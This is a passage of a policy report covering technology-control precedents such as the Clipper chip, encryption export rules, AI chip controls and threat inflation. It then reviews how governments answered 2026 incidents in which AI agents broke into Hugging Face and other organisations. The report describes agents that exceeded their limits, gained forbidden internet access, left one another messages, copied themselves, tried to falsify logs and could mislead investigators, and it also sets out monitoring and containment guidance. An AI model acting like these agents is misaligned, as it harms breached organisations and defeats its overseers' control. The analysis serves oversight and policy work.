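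The government also tried to let people use strong encryption that investigators could still decrypt. In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Each call began with a block of data that identified the chip, and a 16-bit checksum confirmed that the block was valid. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that a user could generate false blocks until one passed the check. This took less than an hour on average because a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. The user could then encrypt calls with the chip without leaving investigators a usable key. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

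Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley. In 1995 he sued the government because he would have needed a licence to publish the source code. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the case set no final precedent. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review.

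By the 1990s, export controls were poorly suited to encryption software that anyone could download. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. Some of the damage from the controls continued after they ended. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back to the weak export-grade encryption of the 1990s, because developers had never removed it.

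### Fast computers and AI chips

Ordinary products soon passed any fixed limit on computer speed, although computers had seemed easier to control because they are physical objects. In 1999, American exporters needed government clearance to sell about 50 countries, including China and Russia, any computer that performed more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. Officials feared that buyers would use such computers to design nuclear weapons and missiles. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for the general public, exceeded the limit, and Apple advertised it surrounded by tanks. In 2000, Japan required export permission for Sony's PlayStation 2 because its graphics processor could conceivably help to guide a missile.

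Washington kept raising the speed above which it controlled computer exports, and the limit reached 190,000 million theoretical operations per second in 2002. If computers double in speed every 18 months, home computers will reach a limit set at ten times their current speed in about five years. The fear that consumer machines could serve military purposes had some basis, since the US Air Force built a supercomputer from about 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles in 2010. But a rule that covers millions of game consoles is almost impossible to enforce.

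The present controls on AI chips are narrower. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips, fearing that China would use them to modernise its armed forces and extend its surveillance. The rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of data transfer between chips. Nvidia, the leading supplier, responded with the A800 and H800, which complied because they exchanged data more slowly. The department restricted these chips too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20.

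Policy then changed direction several times:

| Date | US decision |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Joe Biden's administration extends controls to most countries and adds the weights of the most advanced closed models |
| April 2025 | President Donald Trump's administration requires a licence to sell the H20 to China |
| May 2025 | It abandons Biden's worldwide rule before companies have to comply |
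| August 2025 | It permits H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that China may buy the faster H200, with 25 per cent going to the US government |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts to consider H200 sales case by case instead of presuming refusal |

The January 2026 rule did not extend this treatment to Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips. The revenue share is hard to reconcile with the original argument, because paying the Treasury a quarter of a chip's price does not reduce any danger the chip poses to the country.

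People disagree about whether the controls have worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, the version Nvidia designed to comply with the first rule. Chinese companies also released the Qwen and GLM models that later copied themselves in the self-replication tests. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip embargo, not money, was his company's problem, so the controls may have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. In December 2025, US prosecutors said they had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of chips. The drawbacks of the controls are clearer, since Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in a single quarter after the H20 decision, and China retaliated against US chip policy by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

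### The charge of threat inflation

Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, argued that Washington was exaggerating the danger of cyberattacks much as it had exaggerated the danger from Iraq before the 2003 war. They used a definition from political science, in which threat inflation means an attempt by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. Officials who want a larger budget, companies that want contracts and journalists who want a dramatic story can all inflate a threat while sincerely believing their own warnings.

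The comparison with Iraq rests on two patterns. The first is grouping dangers of very different sizes. The Bush administration used the term "weapons of mass destruction" for both nuclear weapons, which Iraq was unlikely to have, and chemical and biological weapons, which it was more likely to have but which were much less destructive. The second is circular confirmation. Officials told the *New York Times* anonymously that Iraq had sought tubes for enriching uranium, and Vice President Dick Cheney then cited the newspaper's report on television. Experts at the Energy Department had concluded that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets.

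Brito and Watkins found similar weaknesses in a 2008 report in which a commission on cybersecurity declared that America was losing a battle in cyberspace. The commission listed cases of espionage but did not explain how they showed a national crisis. It also noted that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compare these probes to trying doorknobs, which does not show that anyone got in. They accept that cyberattacks are a real problem but ask for evidence that the public can check.

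Warnings of a single enormous cyberattack date back to at least 1991, when the security writer Winn Schwartau warned Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in 2012. No cyberattack has yet killed Americans on that scale. Princeton CITP's *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either* nevertheless rejects the conclusions of the sceptics Brito and Watkins. A common reply to sceptics is that preparation may have prevented the predicted disasters.

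A record without disasters can be weaker evidence than people assume, whether they credit the defences or think the danger was exaggerated. Suppose an undefended country has a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack each year. Its chance of getting through 20 years without one is only 12 per cent (0.9²⁰), so a quiet record counts heavily against that estimate. But if defences stop nine attacks in ten, the annual risk falls to 1 per cent and the chance of 20 quiet years rises to 82 per cent. If the danger was always exaggerated and the true annual risk is 0.5 per cent, the chance of 20 quiet years is 90 per cent. Such a record therefore barely distinguishes a well-defended country from one that was never in much danger.

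Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more repairing software that might fail on 1 January 2000, and little went wrong. Countries that had spent much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had few problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But these countries depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that foreign suppliers had already made, so the comparison doesn't show that all the work was wasted.

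Two cyberattacks since 2011 were far worse than routine probing of computer networks but far less destructive than the attack on Pearl Harbor, which killed 2,400 people. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. The NotPetya malware attack followed in 2017. Brito and Watkins were right to demand evidence of the threat, but a government that had prepared only for publicly proven threats would have been unprepared for NotPetya.

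Their test also helps in judging claims about AI. The investigators' reports on the Hugging Face intrusion have gaps, but they contain details that outsiders can compare and dispute. No such details support the claim that the next incident will disable a country. Warnings that combine the reported intrusion with that prediction repeat a mistake from the Iraq debate, in which evidence for the smaller, more likely danger made the larger one seem proved.

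### Are AI chips the new uranium?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), is the best-known argument for treating AI like nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, a much stricter definition than the US government's. They expect danger from rival states, terrorists and AI systems that escape human control.

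Under their strategy, states would deter one another from racing for dominance, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and strengthen their own economies and armed forces. To keep AI from terrorists, governments would track advanced chips as they track uranium, protect model weights from theft, and encourage AI companies to block malicious use. The argument for tracking chips is that, like uranium, they are a scarce physical input that states can count and guard.

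| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Enrichment plants or reactors | A few factories, mostly in Taiwan | Training on many chips, or a copy |
| Can a thief duplicate it? | No | No | Yes |
| How inspectors might find it | Radiation, large plants | Sales records, data centres' power use | Hardly at all; the files look like other data |
| Amount that matters | About 8 kg of plutonium | Thousands to train a leading model; one to run a small one | One copy |

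The analogy with plutonium works reasonably well before and during the training of a leading model, because training takes a large and visible data centre. It is much weaker once the model exists, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A company that loses a set of weights may also have to find an unknown number of copies, rather than a fixed amount such as eight kilograms of plutonium. Strict controls on chips also cost the economy more than controls on plutonium, because chips have millions of harmless users.

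Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence between states that they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation deterred each superpower from launching a nuclear attack. In the AI version, states don't dare seek sole control of superintelligence because rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme, bombing data centres. The researchers argue that this deterrent already exists, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that states communicate clearly how they would escalate, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities.

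The threat of sabotage by a rival could discourage a government from taking risks with a dangerous project, including the risk of losing control of it. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point, since a system that escapes control in one country endangers the others. But the rival has to detect the project and judge how close it is to success. A nuclear launch is unmistakable when the sensors work, while AI improves gradually in data centers that also serve ordinary customers. A software fault could also make a training run fail, and the project's owners could mistake it for sabotage.

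Deterrence would be of little use after an agent escaped, because it could have copies running outside the data centre under threat. Bombing the data centre might also destroy records that investigators would need. The nuclear precedent is therefore more useful for preventing a dangerous system from being built than for dealing with one that has escaped.

### Precedents for a machine that acts by itself

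In all five cases, officials expected people to do the harm. They worried about a foreign government with a bomb or a planned economy, a hacker, a criminal using encryption, or an army with faster computers. That assumption affects whether each response would work against an uncontrolled AI agent.

| Case | Government response | Likely use against an uncontrolled agent |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic knowledge | Secrecy | Could delay the spread of closed models; could also hide incidents from defenders |
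| Soviet cybernetics | Independent expert review | Could check claims about what agents can do |
| WarGames | Standards, security plans and training | Could close the weaknesses that agents exploit |
| Encryption | Export licences and a built-in way in for investigators | Little; software spreads, and an agent might exploit the way in |
| Fast computers and AI chips | Limits on hardware exports | Could limit the training and mass copying of large models, but not small ones |

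Secrecy is the least attractive of these options because it would give developers a reason to keep quiet about failures. Disclosure is already slow, and other companies need to know how an agent got in. Protecting the weights of the most capable models is still sensible because it makes those models harder to copy.

Chip controls are a better precedent for controlling autonomous agents than encryption controls, because every copy of an agent needs hardware. But export licences would not have affected the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents ran on their American operator's own servers. Small models also need little hardware. Hardware limits would be more useful against a large population of powerful agents than against the first few.

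The Computer Security Act is the most relevant of the five cases, even though it was aimed at careless employees and thieves. A strong password, a current list of sensitive systems and a trained administrator can obstruct an intruder whether or not it is human. The agents that reached Hugging Face used working credentials belonging to its users, a weakness the witnesses of the 1980s would have recognised. The act also separated the agency that writes civilian standards from the one that gathers foreign intelligence. An uncontrolled agent makes that division harder to maintain, because responders need civilian engineers to repair the systems and intelligence analysts to establish whether a foreign state was involved.

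## How have governments responded to the incidents of 2026?

Governments have responded to the incidents mostly with inquiries, advice and voluntary agreements. The United States matters most because the companies that ran the agents are American. Its federal government asks AI developers to report such incidents but doesn't require them to. The European Union, China and some US states have binding rules, but most of them predate the summer, and they are poorly suited to an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

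### A new name and a voluntary accord

President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach before the break-ins became public. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which he signed on 2 June 2026, encourages developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had proposed 90 days. Neither period would have helped much in July, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI was still testing.

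Trump's order 14434 of 29 September changed the government's term for AI to "super intelligence" but did not deal with the incidents. The new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, according to the text of the order printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until 28 November to propose a definition for Congress to enact, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

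The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the new name conveys what the technology can really do. Hindustan Times suggests another motive, improving the public's increasingly negative view of AI, and mentions a Quinnipiac poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. Either way, the order is nearly the opposite of a securitizing move, because it presents the technology as an opportunity rather than a threat.

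On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. On a single page, they promise to:

- monitor their models during training and use, and make sure that the models do not hack or enter computer systems "in unintended ways"
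- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outsider assess the controls
- appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and see that problems are fixed

The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although Trump has called it "morally binding". It also names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after very different tests. None of the four promises involves telling a victim or the government about an incident, since the reports go to the company's own board.

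The accord's promises address what went wrong at OpenAI. In June, staff there received an alert about a test but were advised that they did not need to stop it. An internal team with the authority to insist on stopping the test might have decided otherwise, and an outside auditor might have asked why so many sandboxes shared one service. But the accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Its signatories accept only that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

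President Biden obtained similar voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The firm also warns that the new accord's signatories could raise antitrust concerns by meeting regularly and setting standards, as they plan to do. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

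Administration officials defended the voluntary approach. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wanted to use more AI to defend critical infrastructure but urged chief executives to monitor the agents working there (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*).

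### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy as chair of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump said the force's purpose was to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests, so the choice of an intelligence chief does not by itself show that the White House sees AI mainly as a threat.

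Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use research, and "model control and accountability". The last comes closest to the danger of uncontrolled agents.

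That week, the force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". But the first meeting considered no new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The warning therefore set no deadline for notification and stated no penalty. Companies may still take it seriously, because one of the four leaders heads the FTC, which can sue companies for deceiving the public. The FTC might be able to sue a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring the accord's promises.

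Michael is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. He described progress on national reporting standards when the force met again on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other infrastructure providers to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. A reporting system would have to combine the developer's account of what its agent did with the victim's account of what happened to its systems, and do so sooner than Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July.

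### Prosecutors, states and Congress

The Justice Department's response is aimed mainly at people who misuse AI. A memo of 13 October, which the department announced on 5 November, names the sources of misuse as foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The memo set up a task force, which includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, to coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, set priorities for them and advise on legislation. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open an investigation or seek charges, which could slow them down, according to National Law Review.

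Actions that nobody told a machine to take are harder to prosecute. The main US computer crime law requires prosecutors to show that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. They could show this for Robert Morris, who meant his worm to spread. By all published accounts, no OpenAI employee intended the agents to enter Hugging Face. Victims could still sue for negligence, which does not require intent.

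On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, though Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Senator Josh Hawley has opened an inquiry into that breach. Such inquiries can force companies to reveal more than they volunteered, but only after an incident has happened.

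Some states have gone further than the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Crowell & Moring reports that Illinois requires safety audits and that California passed a law in October to validate AI auditors.

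California's definition is narrow, however. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July agents injured nobody, and it is debatable whether their attempts to falsify logs met the criteria for deception. A company could therefore discover that hundreds of its agents had broken into another business and still conclude that it did not have to report it to California.

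Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require internal risk management, stronger corporate governance and third-party evaluation. Many of its principles resemble those of the accord, with the main difference that the companies would have to follow them.

### The October guidance

The most practical American measure so far is the guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October. It is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The OpenAI agents in July fit that description closely. But work on the guidance had begun earlier, in response to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, ExecutiveGov reports.

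The guidance sets out ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Install technical controls; 2. Make staff and organisation ready | Give agents only the access a task needs; hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity; 4. Test and protect the monitors | Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Respond | 5. Preserve evidence; 6. Stop the activity | Keep model weights and logs; pause similar agents |
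| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to check that new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Tell affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Inform the public | Share timelines and transcripts with victims |

The guidance covers control incidents, in which an agent oversteps its operator's limits without instruction, and near-misses, which carry a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The messages that OpenAI's agents left one another in May would probably qualify, since the agents had already obtained forbidden internet access. Control incidents also extend beyond hacking. According to National Law Review, the agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without authorisation, contacts outsiders or makes unauthorised payments.

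The guidance is voluntary, as is sharing details of control incidents with NIST and NSA. Companies must still meet existing legal duties to report cybersecurity incidents, but the guidance adds no new ones. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably in a lawsuit or an insurance claim. This could give the guidance some legal force over time, but courts would have to adopt the benchmark case by case.

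### When the AI system is the source

Incident plans usually assume that the organisation responding is the one under attack, so its staff isolate the affected machine, remove the intruder and restore the data from a backup. NIST's existing working definition likewise covers AI systems as victims or targets, as Nelson (2026) explained in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, presented at a NIST workshop in May. In a control incident, however, the operator's computers may be working perfectly while its agent damages someone else's.

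This changes who is likely to notice an incident first and who needs to be told. Under an ordinary plan, OpenAI might have found no intruder and closed the case. Under the October guidance, its staff would check which systems the agent had reached, warn their owners and find out whether similar agents had done the same. They would also cancel any credentials the agent had obtained, because even after it was stopped, another agent could use a password it had left behind.

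It also changes how far investigators can trust their evidence, because an agent, unlike a typical hacked database, may try to mislead the people repairing it. The guidance tells operators to keep agents away from the logs, to treat a model's output as a possible attack on the monitoring software, and to have people verify the key facts. It also advises checking an analysis with models from a different family. The outside investigators at OpenAI had instead relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

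Developers who train a model further after an incident could accidentally reward the behaviour that caused it or teach the model to hide that behaviour. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which avoids both outcomes, but engineers do not yet have a proven way to guarantee it.

Much of the method for responding to AI incidents is unfinished. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises the May workshop, where more than 400 participants identified problems with existing practice. Isolating one computer may not stop an agent that has access to many connected services. Investigators may also struggle to reproduce an incident, because a model can respond differently to the same input. NORAD's engineers had a similar difficulty with a faulty chip, but they could replace the equipment. NIST plans to revise its general incident guidance, though its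 road map sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

### The organisations that were breached

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga argues that the guidance offers little help to organisations that neither built nor ran the agent. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and estimates the true number at over 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of the outside organisations he lists was training or testing an agent when it was affected, so none belonged to the guidance's main audience.

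Late notification especially harms victims because they often delete their logs, typically after 90 days according to the executive. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion 84 days after it happened, which would have left six days to save the evidence under such a policy. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and by then 90-day logs of the breaches would have been deleted.

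He also objects to the exclusion of prompt injection. A victim may be unable to tell a prompt injection from an uninstructed action. The distinction helps developers find out what went wrong with a model, but having to classify the incident first could delay a warning. Developers could avoid this delay by warning the victim immediately and classifying the incident later.

Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, so the executive has a commercial interest in this argument, but his dates and the gap in the guidance do not depend on it. The guidance does tell developers to notify every organisation whose systems an agent exploited, including those that were not its final target. Earlier, in the spring, the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand advised organisations that use agents to introduce them gradually, monitor them closely and keep people responsible for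 them, according to Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*.

That advice only partly resolves the objection, because an agent can breach an organisation that never chose to use it. Such an organisation mostly needs ordinary security, logs that are kept for longer and a contact address that AI companies can find.

### Australia and Britain

Australia's parliament opened an inquiry after the summer's incidents. Its committees can summon witnesses and demand documents, but they cannot fine a company, and enforcing a summons against an executive in California would be difficult. Their recommendations have no legal force unless the government or parliament acts on them.

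Existing Australian law puts the duty to report mainly on the organisation that suffers a breach. Government agencies and larger businesses must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected about a data breach that is likely to cause serious harm. Operators of critical infrastructure must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. Neither duty fits the Medicare case well, because OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patient records, and the Australian government could not report an intrusion it did not know about.

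Britain has a strong testing body, the AI Security Institute, but no law specifically for the most capable models. The institute can examine models before and after release only when developers agree to provide them, and it cannot block a model. Its tests can show that an agent oversteps its limits in a simulation, which gives ministers earlier warning than an incident report would.

In 2024, the British government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill to introduce them. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Under current law, British organisations must report serious breaches of personal data within 72 hours, but an AI developer whose agent causes a breach abroad may have no British duty to report it.

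### The European Union and China

The European Commission has the broadest binding powers over AI developers of any authority considered here. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The Commission can request information, test a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company that gives false or incomplete answers to a formal request for information.

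A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it. They should report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. OpenAI has signed the code, but Meta refused.

It is less clear how the AI Act applies to accidents during testing. The Act exempts research and development on models not yet on the market, and most of the agents in the July attack ran on an unreleased model. The rest ran on a publicly available model, which gives the Commission a stronger basis for asking questions. The definition of a serious incident also depends on outcomes such as death, serious harm to property or serious disruption of infrastructure, and stolen code and credentials do not obviously qualify.

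Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report significant cyber incidents within one hour, and most other network operators to report them within four. The rule covers incidents caused by software faults as well as attacks, so operators do not have to establish who or what was responsible before reporting. This makes it better suited to incidents involving uncontrolled agents than a rule that depends on identifying an attacker. However, the reports go to Chinese authorities, so foreign victims and the public may not hear of the incident.

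China included AI among the dangers officials should prepare for when it revised its national emergency plan in 2025. The plan gives officials a reason to assign responsibilities and hold exercises, but it is weak evidence that they could stop an AI agent. American agencies have published more detailed advice on how to stop one.

| Jurisdiction | What is binding | Who must report | What is voluntary or promised |
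|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Existing cyber and data duties; no general duty on AI developers | Depends on the industry and the data | The accord, the October guidance and a reporting system for developers |
| California and New York | Incident laws (New York's from January 2027) | Developers of the largest models | Reporting of events below the legal threshold |
| Australia | Data breach and infrastructure laws | Mainly the breached organisation | Any changes the inquiry recommends |
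| Britain | Data protection and network security laws | Mainly the breached organisation | Access for the testing institute; a possible AI bill |
| European Union | AI Act | Developers of the most capable models | The deadlines in the code of practice |
| China | Cyber incident reporting rules | Operators of affected networks | Preparations under the emergency plan |

### Talks between governments

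On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Neither government has published a requirement to use the channel or a deadline for replying to messages.

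Such a channel would address the problem that divided the players in RAND's exercise, who could not decide whether to confront China or work with it. An American official who found agents in a power company's network could ask Beijing whether Chinese companies had seen them too. The answer might be false, but the official could independently check technical details such as an address or a sample of the agent's files. The channel would be most useful if officials agreed in advance what to send and tested it before an emergency. Even if governments agree to create a channel, they can easily fail to set it up. Russia and the United States planned a shared warning centre in 2000, but it never opened.

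The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI briefed its members. The briefing created no obligations, and the United States and China can each veto any binding resolution. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* reports that Kratsios argued at the same meeting against new international governance structures that could hold back innovation. A binding agreement through the Council is therefore unlikely for now. Direct talks between Washington and Beijing look more promising, because both governments have said they want them.

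### Should developers have to report?

One argument for mandatory reporting is that outsiders can learn little on their own. According to CNA, companies have often disclosed break-ins weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them. Voluntary disclosure also puts honest companies at a disadvantage, since a company that publishes ten incidents looks more dangerous than a competitor that hides ten. Requiring every developer to report would reduce this disadvantage and help the government notice when the same model has caused small incidents at several unrelated organisations.

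The administration argues that regulation could slow a technology the country needs to grow and to compete with China. Reporting rules have other drawbacks. The definition of a control incident is new, and companies could disagree about what counts as "significant". If reports expose companies to lawsuits, lawyers may keep them as brief as possible. A government database of unrepaired weaknesses would also be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services.

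The argument about growth is stronger against requiring permission to train a model than against requiring reports of what a model did. If four companies disclosed 30 accounts in four months, each averaged about two a month, or five if the estimate of 80 is right. Companies of this size could easily write that many reports, although reporting every near-miss would take much more work.

Reporting deadlines would shorten only part of the delay between an incident and its disclosure. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach one day after it understood what had happened, so a 72-hour deadline would not have sped up disclosure. Most of the delay came earlier, when the company failed to notice the attack. According to the Mitiga executive, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident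 would not shorten that kind of delay, and might give a careless company a reason not to look for incidents. Governments would also need to require companies to monitor their agents, which would cost more.

A presentation in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority of an event that meets a set definition, while information sharing is a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments that helps them learn and prevent incidents. American aviation uses both. Airlines must notify investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents, while pilots can report lesser mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme and gain some protection from penalties.

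A similar arrangement for AI would require developers to notify the victim and the government quickly when an agent enters somebody else's system, and would protect voluntary reports of near-misses. This fits the evidence better than a purely voluntary system or strict regulation of all AI agents, because it targets the delays that hurt victims most without requiring the government to decide how companies should build their models. It would not cover a freely available model that somebody runs at home, since there may be no developer monitoring it.

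On 2 December, the administration announced work with AI developers and infrastructure providers to strengthen their digital defences. *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (The Blaze, 2026) quotes the administration's statement that advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The limited damage so far is consistent with that assessment, but officials depend on companies to report incidents voluntarily, so they have a weak basis for judging how long it will remain true. In the statement, the administration mainly urged organisations to adopt encryption that future quantum computers cannot break, but this would not stop an AI agent that logs in with a stolen password.

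Even voluntary sharing depends on a law with an uncertain future. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor their networks for threats and share what they find. Some of this activity might otherwise break wiretapping and surveillance rules. The act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress revived it, and in November 2026 it was due to expire again the next month. Company lawyers are unlikely to recommend sharing sensitive logs if that protection may disappear, even if the Super Intelligence Force asks for them.

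## Why do armed forces build autonomous systems that they also fear?

The US Army was looking for AI agents that could attack an enemy's computers with little supervision while US civilian agencies were advising developers on how to keep such agents within their limits. American officers trust autonomous systems less than systems that share control with a person, but armed forces have practical reasons to build them.

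### Speed, lost links and numbers

A machine can respond when a person would be too slow. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres per second crosses a warship's radar horizon about 27 kilometres away, which leaves the crew around 90 seconds to identify it, decide and fire. Since about 1980, some warships have carried guns that can do all this automatically. But such systems also make mistakes quickly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which rely heavily on automation, mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

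Army Cyber Command applies the same reasoning to computer networks. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an article for the command, calls speed the command's primary weapon. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) quotes Brandon Pugh, the army's principal cyber adviser, as saying after the army's April exercise on AI cyberattacks that "we don't have the luxury of sitting around".

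Autonomy also helps when communications fail. An enemy can stop a remotely piloted drone by jamming its radio link, but a drone that steers itself may still reach the target. Autonomy reduces the need for pilots, too. Each of the 117 drones in Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases had its own pilot, so an army that wanted to fly 10,000 drones this way would need 10,000 pilots and as many radio links. In August 2023, the Pentagon launched a programme called Replicator to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years and offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. It reportedly delivered only hundreds in that time.

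Armed forces also build these systems because a rival may build them first. "Whoever wins AI, wins," President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September, as quoted in Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*. On this view, a weapon can be worth building even if its owners distrust it, because facing a rival that had the only one would be worse.

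### Perimeter and the "Dead Hand"

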